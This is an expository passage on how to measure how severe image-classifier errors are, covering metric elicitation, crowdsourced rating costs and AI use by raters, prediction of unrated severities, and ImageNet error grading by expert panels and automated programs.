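Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width. A missed cancer is then (1 − a)/a times as bad as a false alarm, where a is the weight. For example, a weight of 0.125 makes it seven times as bad.

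In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to compare charts showing how many patients out of 100 each classifier would get right and wrong. All ten knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing the charts was easier than naming a number. The weights recovered from their choices correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers to 15 further comparisons. This is encouraging, but some of those comparisons may have been easy, and the study didn't test another method for comparison.

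Metric elicitation is harder to use for a severity matrix. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) builds on a multiclass version that gives each class one weight for its accuracy. Labelling a truck "car" lowers the accuracy for trucks as much as labelling it "frog", so this version treats the two errors as equally bad. Recovering the whole matrix for ten classes would mean estimating 90 severities, and few people could compare two tables with 100 entries each.

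Showing people a few concrete predictions may work better. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) study classifiers that can give several labels when unsure, in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* They use a single number to describe how much a user values a short list, and estimate it by showing the user a few examples, chosen so that either answer halves the number's possible range. They point out that for a picture of a car, a user might prefer a list of three vehicles to a shorter list of "car" and an animal. Their formula can't represent this preference because it depends only on the length of the list and whether it contains the right label.

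A builder could use the same idea to measure how many times worse one error is than another. Suppose two programs differ only in that one labels ten trucks "car" and the other labels two trucks "frog". If a user has no preference between them, one "frog" is as bad as five "cars". If the user prefers the first program, the builder could ask again with 20 "car" errors. The method assumes that the tenth error bothers people as much as the first, which may not be true if they start to lose patience.

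### The cost of rating every error

Olmo and colleagues paid about 2.2 cents per rating. The table shows what rating every error in both directions would cost at that rate, before any platform fees.

| Classes | Ordered pairs | 50 raters per pair | 10 raters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | $100 | $20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | $11,000 | $2,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | $1.1 million | $222,000 |

Counting each pair of CIFAR-100 classes once, as Olmo and colleagues do, gives 4,950 pairs and would halve the $11,000. They chose not to collect ratings for this dataset and used WordNet instead. Wages have also risen: in 2025 Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid survey participants $15 an hour, compared with Olmo and colleagues' $12. The higher rate would add a quarter to each cost estimate.

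Rating all 9,900 errors at the 2020 pace would take one person more than 18 hours, which is too long for a single sitting. Olmo and colleagues suggest showing each worker only some of the wrong labels for a class, which requires more workers. One error may then look worse than another just because stricter workers rated it. If every worker also rates the same few errors, researchers can estimate how strict each worker is and adjust for it.

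With 1,000 classes, paying people to rate every possible error wastes money, because a classifier will never make most of them. It is better to start with the errors it makes on test images, then add any others that could be demeaning or dangerous.

### Raters who use AI

Both collections date from before chatbots were in wide use, and builders can't repeat them on the same platform. According to a notice on its website, Amazon Mechanical Turk was to close permanently on September 30, 2026. Its data had already become hard to trust. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey there and on Prolific, a rival platform. They suspected 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants of using AI, compared with 8% on Prolific. They based this mainly on participants copying the questions and pasting in long answers, or saying they had used AI.

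These figures, like most other evidence, are for surveys with written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Severity ratings need only a click, so workers have less reason to use a chatbot.

Carelessness may be the bigger danger for ratings. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answered the question easily, so Xu and Malkin think these people may have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

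On Olmo and colleagues' scale, random clicks average 2. If a fifth of raters click at random, an error that should score 0.5 will average about 0.8, and one that should score 3.5 will average about 3.2. The order stays the same on average, but egregious errors look milder than they are.

Ratings from AI could have the opposite effect and raise the apparent agreement between raters, which a later section uses to estimate the human ceiling. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were more alike than the others, and the same may be true of ratings.

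Trivial filter questions like those of Olmo and colleagues no longer offer much protection, because AI can answer them. Speed is not a reliable sign of AI use either. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned unusually fast answers. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others (a median of 10 minutes against 6), although the difference was not statistically significant.

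Asking people not to use AI costs nothing and may help. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that such requests, together with obstacles such as disabling copy and paste, roughly halved AI use in a summarising task. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero when Xu and Malkin asked participants to avoid AI, though with 50 people per group, this could be chance. Disabling copy and paste backfired on Mechanical Turk, where 29.4% of responses were then low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

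The request also deterred some AI agents that can fill in a survey on their own. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the survey. Claude finished 17 of 30 attempts without the request and none with it, while Perplexity finished 21 without it and 7 with it. Gemini refused every time. The survey also asked about AI use, and the agents reported this truthfully in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions. Newer agents may behave differently, so it is worth testing a survey on current ones before launching it.

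In a severity survey, it helps to ask people "why?" after a few of their ratings, as Christie and colleagues did in their pilot. The answers show how people understood the question, and pasted or irrelevant answers help identify raters whose ratings may be unreliable.

### When groups of raters disagree

Some disagreement is noise, so the first step is to check whether groups differ by more than chance would produce. With the spread in Christie and colleagues' ratings, a half-point difference needs about 50 raters in each group to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. A general sample of 50 people may include only five from the group that an error insults. Recruiting more people from that group to rate the errors that concern them is cheaper than enlarging the whole survey.

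Kang and Mussmann treat a split vote on an image's label as a sign that either label is defensible, so a mistake there is minor. Split opinions about severity need to be read differently, because an average can hide strong objections. Publishing the full distribution of ratings for each group of raters shows those objections, and a builder can then flag any error that a substantial part of one group finds egregious.

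When real differences between people remain, it may be better not to average their answers. The ten people in Ali and colleagues' study had weights from 0.031 to 0.359, so one considered a missed cancer 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two considered it 31 times as bad. Averaging the weights gives a ratio of about 5.5, but averaging the ratios gives 10.5. The median ratio is between 6 and 7 and is less sensitive to this choice, but it ignores how far the other people are from it.

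A builder can also check which decisions the disagreement affects. All ten people would want the classifier to flag a patient with a 50% chance of cancer, and none would want it to flag one with a 1% chance. At 20%, eight would want the patient flagged and two would not. Similarly, a builder can score two classifiers with each group's severity matrix. If the same classifier scores better with every matrix, the builder can choose it without settling whose ratings should count.

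## Predicting severity for errors nobody has rated

Paying people to rate every possible error is too expensive when there are many classes. Adding one class to a list of 100 creates 200 new possible errors, because the classifier can mistake the new class for any of the old ones, or any of the old ones for the new class.

A builder can estimate the missing severity ratings in four main ways: predict them from attributes of the classes, predict them from a neural network's features, infer them from the pattern of existing ratings, or ask a language model. All four still need some human ratings, either to learn from or to check the results.

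### Predicting from attributes

In the pilot by Christie and colleagues, people gave reasons such as gender for their judgements. This led the researchers to build a predictor from attributes, which are simple properties, such as "is natural", that many classes can have or lack. The predictor learns from rated errors how much each attribute matters. It can then score an error between two new classes if their attributes are known.

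The first step is to record which attributes each class has. A person can do this, or automatic attribute detectors can vote on a sample of images from each class. The next step is to describe each pair of classes with two entries per attribute. The first entry is 1 if exactly one of the classes has the attribute (a logical XOR), and the second is 1 if both have it (a logical AND).

Christie and colleagues give the example of someone searching for pictures of mountains. A mountain is natural and has large objects, a tall building has large objects but isn't natural, and the countryside is natural but has no large objects. The descriptors are:

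| Pair | Only one is natural | Only one has large objects | Both are natural | Both have large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, tall building | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mountain, countryside | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tall building, countryside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest prediction adds a starting value and a weight for each entry that is 1. Suppose the starting value is 2.5 and the weights are 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, in the order of the columns. Returning a tall building for a mountain has a predicted annoyance of 2.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.5, and returning the countryside has 2.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2. Counting the differences would produce a tie, because each pair differs in one attribute. These weights are invented, but Christie and colleagues also expect a typical user to mind the tall building more.

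They learned the weights in two ways, with a regressor and a ranker. The regressor predicts the annoyance rating, and its training penalises only the part of a miss that exceeds a set tolerance. Their version also lets the effect of one attribute depend on the others, which a plain weighted sum can't do. The ranker is trained on pairs of errors to give the more annoying error a clearly higher score. Only the order of its scores is meaningful, which is enough for sorting search results.

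The descriptor stays the same when the true and predicted classes are swapped, so it can't represent an error that is worse than its reverse. A builder could fix this by splitting "only one has it" into "only the true class has it" and "only the predicted class has it", much as Tversky's formula does for similarity. The model would need ratings in both directions to learn the difference.

### Faces, scenes and noisy ratings

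Christie and colleagues tested the method on their annoyance ratings, with 63 attributes for public figures and 62 for scenes. They trained it on 40 of the 60 public figures or 60 of the 80 scene types, tuned the settings on 10 more, and predicted the ratings for errors among the last 10. They averaged the results over at least 200 random splits. Neither class in a test error appeared in the training data. Most builders probably face an easier task, since they usually add a new class to a list of classes that already have ratings.

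The method beat every simpler alternative tested. One predicted the same average annoyance for every error. Others compared basic image features, such as layout and colour, with or without learned weights. Two more used attributes, but one counted the differences without weighting them and the other ignored what the classes shared. The attribute detectors worked from the same basic features as the alternatives, so the improvement came from using attributes, not from better image data.

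However, the predicted order was much less accurate for scenes than for faces. The chart of rank correlations goes up to 0.8 for faces but only 0.25 for scenes, so no method exceeded 0.25 on scenes, even with attributes filled in by hand.

Noisy ratings may explain much of this. Predicting the same value for every scene error gave a mean squared error of no more than about 0.23, or a typical miss of less than half a point. The standard error of each scene's average rating was 0.57 points. The true differences between scene errors may therefore have been small compared with the noise, which no method can predict. More raters per error might have improved the result more than a better method.

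The practical benefit for scenes was also small. In a simulated image search, Christie and colleagues tested their method against two others, counting shared attributes and comparing basic image features. The average annoyance of the scenes returned was between 3.62 and 3.76 out of 5 for all three methods.

Attributes also have to suit the classes. Christie and colleagues point out that attributes of faces are irrelevant to furniture, so a mixed list of animals, vehicles and household objects needs a broad vocabulary. However, the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the number of classes. With 60 attributes, 100 classes need 6,000 yes-or-no answers, and each further class needs 60 more. Adding one class to those 100 creates 200 new possible errors, and rating them directly would take 2,000 answers with ten raters each.

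### Predicting from a network's features

A neural network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, before it scores the classes. Similar pictures tend to have similar features, so a program can use the network to calculate the distance between any two classes without anyone choosing attributes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) does this for ImageNet by comparing the weights that classifiers use to score each class. It combines the results from several classifiers and rescales them from 0 to 1, which gives a distance for every pair of the 1,000 classes without any human ratings.

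Like the distances that put lizards close to fruit, such a table may not match what people find similar. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) compared the similarity of classes' average features with the mistakes people made when labelling LVIS, a large collection of photographs. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.135. The paper calls the link robust because it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains only about 2% of the variation. Most pairs of classes had few or no recorded confusions, which may have made the correlation look weaker than it is.

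Human judgements can help to correct the features. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, gave each feature a weight and chose the weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings. The similarity of pictures i and j is

s(i, j) = w₁ · f₁(i) · f₁(j) + w₂ · f₂(i) · f₂(j) + …

where f₁(i) is the first feature of picture i and w₁ is its weight.

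Suppose a network has only two features, one for wheels and one for the colour green. A green truck has the values 2 and 2, a red car 2 and 0, and a frog 0 and 3. With equal weights of 1, the truck's similarity to the car is 4 and its similarity to the frog is 6. If people's ratings lead to weights of 1.5 for wheels and 0.2 for green, its similarity to the car becomes 6 and its similarity to the frog 1.2. Real features seldom have such clear meanings, but the weights work in the same way.

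In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) replaced the weights with a full matrix, so that any feature of one picture can interact with any feature of the other. They fitted it to 112,784 comparisons in which people had chosen which of two birds looked more like a third. Guessing would predict 50% of the choices. The original features predicted 67.8%, separate weights for each feature 78.0%, and the full matrix 90.3%.

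The full matrix also let the similarity of A to B differ from the similarity of B to A, which improved the predictions. A severity matrix built this way could therefore score an error and its reverse differently.

Network features help with new classes mainly because a network can produce them for any picture. A map fitted only to similarity judgements has no position for an object that nobody has compared. With transformed features, a builder could take 20 pictures of the new class, calculate their similarity to pictures of every other class, and average the results to get a new row and column.

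It is less clear how accurate these predictions would be. Attarian and colleagues predicted judgements less accurately for pictures left out of the training data, and did not test entirely new species. All their pictures were of birds from four families, so the same transformation might not work for trucks. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, also tried reweighting features using a small number of human judgements and found the results unstable.

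One study compared 611 networks with methods that use people's written descriptions of each item, and the descriptions predicted human similarity judgements better on average. Combining descriptions with network features worked best for images, sounds and videos. Descriptions also take less work to collect, because people describe each item once instead of comparing it with all the others. Computer-written captions worked poorly, although current models may well write better ones.

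For most image classifiers, a sensible starting point is probably one of the public models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on human similarity judgements. Because similarity is not the same as severity, the last step is to collect severity ratings for a few hundred errors and fit a regression that predicts those ratings from similarity. The regression can also use attributes and distance in a label hierarchy as inputs.

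### Completing the matrix

Matrix completion uses only the ratings. *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2012) describes the standard version, which fills in the missing entries while keeping the rank of the matrix as low as possible. A matrix has a low rank if a few underlying patterns can explain all its entries. For recommender systems, this means assuming that a few factors determine which films or products people like.

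In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of every other row. Suppose people rate a dog labelled "spoon" 4, a dog labelled "airplane" 8 and a cat labelled "spoon" 3. The dog's "airplane" rating is twice its "spoon" rating, so the method doubles the cat's "spoon" rating and predicts 6 for a cat labelled "airplane".

A higher-rank matrix can capture more patterns but needs more ratings. An n × n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) free parameters. With 100 classes and rank 5, that is 975 parameters for 9,900 possible errors. Because ratings are noisy, people would have to rate well over 975 errors, but perhaps not all 9,900.

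The zeros on the diagonal are a problem because they can give even a simple table the highest possible rank. In a table with 0 on the diagonal and 9 everywhere else, for example, no row is a combination of the others. It is therefore better to treat the diagonal as missing and put the zeros back afterwards.

Exceptions are a more serious problem. If most confusions between primates are mild, the method will tend to predict that labelling a person a gorilla is mild too. It also can't predict anything useful about a class that has no ratings, so it is better for filling in a partly rated matrix than for adding a new class.

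Christie and colleagues left matrix completion for future work, and no one seems to have tested it on a severity matrix since. It has worked with other human judgements. In *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017), 194 people each compared 974 random pairs of face photographs. The researchers then used matrix completion to estimate how each person would rate all 13,233 photographs, and took the median rating for each photograph.

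Their matrix had a row for each person, and a severity survey could use the same layout, with one row per rater and one column per error. The builder would then estimate each rater's missing answers before averaging the ratings, and could still see where groups of raters disagree.

### Asking a language model

A language model can answer the same question as the human raters for every error on the list. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* tested how closely such answers match people's, using image descriptions in Chinese. The researchers changed one character in correct descriptions of eight photographs to create an error in someone's age or gender, or in the colour or type of their clothing. For example, a man in a yellow shirt became a woman, or his shirt became purple.

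This produced 32 altered descriptions. Twenty-five university students rated the quality of each one twice, once next to the photograph and once next to the correct description. They judged gender errors worst, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, descriptions with colour errors scored 16 points lower than those with age errors.

GPT-4o was much more lenient about colour. It scored colour errors slightly higher than age errors, though the difference could be chance. DeepSeek-V3 was also lenient about colour, but its ratings were closest to people's overall, although it was given only text. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with people who had read the correct description and 0.77 with people who had seen the photograph. Its lead was narrow, since other models did slightly better on two of the four reported correlations. Doubao was the only model to reproduce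 the human order, but it separated the types of error less clearly than people did.

The human ranking is uncertain. In an earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues (2020), people judged colour errors worst, followed by gender, type of clothing and age. The newer study did not reproduce this order, although it was expected to. In both studies, people judged gender and colour errors worse than clothing and age errors, so the results differ only in the order within each pair. The earlier participants worked online and saw the correct description together with the photograph, which may explain the difference. If the human ranking changes this easily, it is more realistic to expect a language model to separate severe errors from mild ones than to rank every type correctly.

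These results come from old models and concern errors in image descriptions, not class labels. A description with the wrong shirt colour gets one detail wrong, while labelling a truck "frog" gets the whole object wrong. Tests of models from 2026 have mostly used errors in text, which are even less like labelling errors, but they do show how well current models can grade an error once someone has pointed it out.

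Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade the severity of mistakes made by programs that read text from images. Its scores correlated with readers' ratings at 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese. By readers' ratings, the 10% of errors that it scored as most severe contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers rated worst. The correlations may be higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers sampled evenly from errors that the model had rated low, medium and high.

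The model assigns a probability to each of five levels, worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To avoid ties, they also used the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities, as the score. If the model gives 60% to the second level and 40% to the third, the score is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. Taking only the most likely level would give 0.25, the same score as for an error with 100% on the second level.

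*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) found that, in translation, grading errors is a separate skill from finding them. GPT-5.4 found 74.7% of the errors that experts had graded as major (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). When it also had to grade an error 3 or higher for it to count, the figure fell to 61.3%. Another human expert scored 65.3% and 54.0%, so people underrated major errors too. GPT-5.4 cost about $85 per 10,000 translations. At that rate, grading all 999,000 ImageNet errors would cost about $8,500, and probably less, since two class names are shorter than a passage and its translation.

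A model can rank errors in the right order and still be far too strict or too lenient, which rank correlations don't reveal. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the average scores of different language models were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by at most 1%. The models also tended to give weak essays higher marks than people did and strong essays lower ones. A builder can correct both problems by fitting a line or curve that maps the model's scores to people's ratings of the same errors.

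Strictness matters most when there is a cut-off for egregious errors. In a small pilot for *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), language models graded 100 written answers and caught every one that a human expert considered severe, but they flagged about five times as many as the expert did. The reported percentages imply that, at one of the stricter cut-offs, the models flagged 11 answers and the expert agreed on 2. Catching both is weak evidence that a model will miss nothing, but the pilot does suggest using a language model to choose errors for people to check, not to make the final decision.

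Models that accept images also do not yet match people's similarity judgements. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, gave three Qwen3-VL models the odd-one-out task from the THINGS data. The models matched 37% to 41% of people's choices when they answered immediately and 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. Training on human choices raised this to 56% to 57%, compared with a ceiling of about 69%. Telling one of the models which property had mattered most to people made it worse at the task, so listing the important attributes in a prompt may not help. These are fairly small open models, and the best current ones may do better.

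### Choosing which errors people should still rate

None of these tests used class labels, so a builder has to check any predictions against some human ratings. The following procedure keeps the number of ratings small:

1. Predict the severity of every error in two different ways, such as transformed image features and a language model. Ask the language model the exact question that people will answer, once for each direction.
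2. Have people rate about 200 errors, chosen at random from each part of the predicted range. With ten raters per error, this would cost roughly $50 at the rates in the previous section.
3. Use these ratings to put both sets of predictions on the human scale. Leave out all the errors that involve a few chosen classes, then use those errors to test how well the predictions work for a new class.
4. Send every error that could be demeaning or dangerous to human raters, whatever its predicted severity. For demeaning errors, include people from the group concerned.
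5. Rank the remaining errors by how often the classifier makes them, multiplied by the difference between the two predictions. Have people rate the errors at the top of the list.
6. Add the new ratings to the data, update the predictions and repeat.

Here is step 5 with invented figures:

| Error | Times per 10,000 images | Prediction from features | Prediction from language model | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
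| Cat labelled fox | 15 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Truck labelled bus | 40 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Truck labelled frog | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cat labelled "fox" comes first because the two methods give different predictions for it and the error is fairly common. The truck labelled "frog" can wait because the two predictions agree and the error is rare.

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so each round should also include some errors chosen at random, for the same reason that Roads and Love added checking trials to ImageNet-HSJ. Once new ratings no longer improve the predictions for these random errors, it is better to stop the rounds and spend any further money on more raters for the errors that affect a decision.

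## Grading errors image by image

Class-level scores can be badly wrong for a particular picture. One very accurate classifier predicted "hamster" for an ImageNet picture officially labelled "syringe". The picture shows a chinchilla, which looks much like a hamster and has no ImageNet class, yet almost any severity matrix would rank this error among the most absurd. The example comes from Vasudevan and colleagues, whose expert panel graded errors one picture at a time.

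### What the class names leave out

Sometimes the official label is wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. These figures come from seven trained annotators who relabelled all 50,000 images. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, so a classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

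Wrong labels distort the egregious end of the scale most, because real egregious errors are rare. Suppose one label in 500 is absurdly wrong, and a classifier gets all of those pictures right but makes one truly absurd error per 2,000 pictures. Scoring 10,000 pictures with a severity matrix would then give 25 egregious errors, 20 of which would be correct answers.

The pictures that classifiers find hardest are often mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) identified 1,892 validation images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those with a definite new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Researchers should therefore check the labels before putting a classifier's worst errors in a survey.

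A language model can help choose which labels to check. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rechecked images for which GPT-4o's answer differed from their annotators' label. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing where each came from. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. Even careful relabelling still leaves some doubt. Guo compared the 2026 labels with an earlier relabelling, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

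A picture can also show objects from more than one class, and Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images do. Their picture of a barbershop also contains a television, a wall clock and a vase. Multi-label accuracy, a common remedy, accepts any of these as the answer. This may be too generous, because a user would probably be puzzled to see a barbershop labelled "vase". The new annotations mark objects as "dominant" if people notice them immediately, so a builder could give no penalty for naming a dominant object and a small penalty for naming something in the background.

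If the answer matches nothing in the picture, a builder can still use the severity matrix M by taking the mildest score that any of the correct labels allows:

severity(x, j) = the smallest M(i, j) over all classes i in picture x

where j is the classifier's answer. With the made-up matrix from the first section, "frog" scores 9 for a picture of a truck and 5 for a picture of a cat, so it scores 5 for a picture of both. The drawback is that cluttered pictures get lenient scores, since every extra object is another chance of a low one.

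Finally, the object may be an odd example of its class, such as a stove that looks like a laundry hamper. *ImageNet-X* (2022) recorded 16 factors that can make a picture unusual. Three of them were about twice as common among one classifier's errors as in the full set: texture, subcategory and occlusion (something hiding part of the object). These factors help explain why the classifier failed, but people may forgive some of the resulting errors more readily than others. People can see that the stove looks like a hamper, but a misleading texture may fool only the classifier.

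### Five reviewers and 676 errors

Vasudevan and colleagues started with 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had already collected multiple labels. Their classifier, ViT-3B, appeared to get 676 of them wrong. The panel worked as follows:

1. Earlier reviewers had already rejected 455 of the 676 answers. The other 221 were new, so all five panel members judged each of them. They could see the accepted labels, the rejected ones and other pictures of the class.
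2. They discussed every answer on which they were not unanimous, and those in the minority made their case. Then they voted. The majority decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". This step removed 140 answers from the list of errors.
3. They re-examined the remaining 536, removed another 158, and gave each of the last 378 a severity and a category.

Of the 676 apparent errors, 298 (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of bad labels. A diagram in the paper has slightly different totals, with 294 removed and 382 left.

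The discussions changed some outcomes because one reviewer would find evidence that the others had missed. In one case, the classifier had labelled a yellow car "taxi". The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found photographs of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate design. Crowd workers who spend seven seconds on a rating don't have time for this kind of research.

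The panel judged 40.7% of the 378 errors to be major, meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes, and the rest to be minor. For example, labelling a kuvasz "Great Pyrenees" was minor, since both are large white dogs, while labelling dough "jigsaw puzzle" was major.

But the pieces of dough were shaped a bit like jigsaw pieces, so many people would understand the mistake at once. "Major" describes how clearly wrong the answer is, not how hard the error is to understand. An error can therefore be both major and explicable, so the 40.7% probably overestimates the share of errors people would find egregious.

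The panel also sorted the errors into four categories:

| Category | What went wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The classifier confused two similar classes | Wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The object has no class, so the classifier named a similar one | Chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The surroundings suggested something that isn't there | Desk, mouse and screen labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% |
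| Non-prototypical | The object is an odd example of its class | Stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

Greedy Soups, a more accurate classifier than ViT-3B, made 249 errors, of which 35.7% (about 90) were major. ViT-3B made about 155 major errors. But the share of errors that were major was not significantly lower for Greedy Soups, so there is no clear sign that better classifiers eliminate the worst errors first.

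Vasudevan and colleagues warn that the grades reflect the worldview of five people who are not experts on dogs or other animals. Another limitation is that these reviewers seem to have been the paper's five authors, not ordinary users. To limit their influence, they let the validation images define each class, even when this clashed with their personal definition. They reviewed only pictures where the classifier disagreed with the label, so they never saw those where the classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label.

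### The ImageNet-M test set

Vasudevan and colleagues used the panel's grades to build ImageNet-M (for "major"), a small test set on which a perfect score is meant to be possible. They ran three more classifiers on the 155 pictures where ViT-3B had made major errors. They kept the 68 pictures on which at least three of the four classifiers made a major error, and tried to list every acceptable label for each.

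More than half of these errors (36 of 68) were fine-grained, so a classifier could do badly on this set without making any errors that people would call absurd.

ViT-3B scored zero because the set consists of its errors. Most older classifiers, going back to AlexNet from 2012, got between 10 and 25 pictures right, although they are far less accurate overall. They presumably benefited from the selection, which picked out the weaknesses of four newer classifiers. The best score in the paper was 42 out of 68, by a version of the CoCa model that played no part in the selection. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from roughly 50% to 73%.

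Vasudevan and colleagues advise against judging a model by its score alone. They imagine one model that gets 40 pictures right and makes only minor errors, and another that gets 55 right but makes only major errors. The first could be the better choice for some uses, but someone would have to look at the errors to find this out.

There seem to be no published ImageNet-M scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The test would be easy to run, since TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, includes the 68 pictures and the panel's corrected labels. The closest recent results come from Volkov and colleagues and cover the whole validation set. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6% but barely changed that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet (91.33% to 91.38%). Many of GPT-5.4's correct answers therefore count as errors under the original labels, so using those labels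 to compare how severe models' errors are would be unfair to it.

### Superclasses and automatic grading

Few teams can convene a panel for every new classifier. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that sorts errors into the panel's categories. The program relies on 161 superclasses, groups of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The researchers defined them by hand after going through all 1,000 classes. Each superclass contains 2 to 31 classes, with a median of 4, and 74 classes belong to none.

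The superclasses are a simple human model of error severity, with one grade for confusions within a group and another for all other errors. Their average size of 6.7 implies about 1,080 memberships across 926 classes, so some classes must belong to more than one group. This overlap avoids a fault of the pruned WordNet tree, in which a knife has to be either a tool or a weapon.

The program applies six checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits:

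| Check | Condition | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class overlap | The answer means the same as the label or includes it | African elephant labelled "tusker" | Correct |
| Missing label | The answer names something else in the picture | Ox by a barn labelled "barn" | Correct |
| Fine-grained | The answer and a correct label share a superclass | French horn labelled "cornet" | Minor |
| Out of vocabulary | The picture shows a similar object that has no class | Butterflyfish labelled "rock beauty" | Minor |
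| Non-prototypical | The panel had listed the picture as an odd example | Whistle labelled "perfume" | Explainable |
| Spurious correlation | The answer and a correct label often appear together | Ski mask labelled "ski" | Explainable |

If none of the checks fits, the program labels the error a model failure, the most severe grade. The checks run from the mildest explanation to the most serious, so an error with several possible explanations gets the mildest one.

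The out-of-vocabulary check is the most elaborate. The program finds the ten training images most similar to the picture and continues only if at least one of them has a label from the same superclass as the answer. It then collects possible names from WordNet and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose the name that fits best. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the error counts as out of vocabulary. The check for spurious correlations is simpler and uses a list of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in other pictures.

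Peychev and colleagues ran the program on 962 models. In more accurate models, a smaller share of the errors were model failures. For the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of the errors that remained after the first two checks. Among models of similar accuracy, those trained on more pictures had a smaller share of model failures. These results are more encouraging than the panel's comparison of two classifiers, which found no significant difference in the share of major errors. The findings are compatible, because two classifiers are too few to show a trend and a model failure is not the same as a major error.

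### Unexplained errors and egregious errors

The program found no explanation for 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors. It chose the same category as the panel for 73.1% of the other 316. That is only 4.4 percentage points more than the 68.7% a program would have matched by always answering "fine-grained", the category the panel chose for 217 of the 316. The program matched the panel on only 7 of the 29 errors that the panel categorized as spurious correlations.

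Peychev and colleagues examined the 85 disagreements and found that the panel's category was clearly better in 32 of them. This suggests that many of the errors fit more than one category, although the researchers were judging their own program.

The unexplained errors were not necessarily egregious, since the panel had put 39 of the 62 in one of the two fine-grained categories, which means that it saw a confusion between similar things. In many of these cases the program may have lacked the right superclass.

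The program also explains many errors that people would find obviously wrong. The panel judged about 155 errors to be major, so even if these included all 62 unexplained errors, the program explained more than 90 major ones. Such cases are likely because the program selects the mildest explanation available. For example, labelling a ski mask "ski" counts as explainable because masks and skis often appear together, but a user who sees no skis in the picture may judge the error more harshly.

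The program also fails to explain some errors that a person can understand. The classifier answered "jinrikisha", a type of rickshaw, for a picture with the labels "airship" and "analog clock". The out-of-vocabulary check didn't explain this error because none of the ten most similar training images showed an open cart. Peychev and colleagues point out that the answer arguably referred to the carriages in the street, which anyone looking at the picture could see.

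None of the checks measures harm or insult, so if a superclass contained both edible and poisonous mushrooms, the program would rate a deadly confusion between them as minor. The program is most useful to a builder for sorting errors before people grade them. The raters should see the pictures, and their sample should include both explained and unexplained errors.

### Severity in image descriptions

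Vision-language models used as classifiers answer in their own words, so an answer may not be on the list of classes. Kisel and colleagues convert such answers to the class with the most similar name. For Qwen3-VL, this produced a correct label for only 38.75% of the off-list answers. The converted label can be stranger than the original answer, so raters should grade the original.

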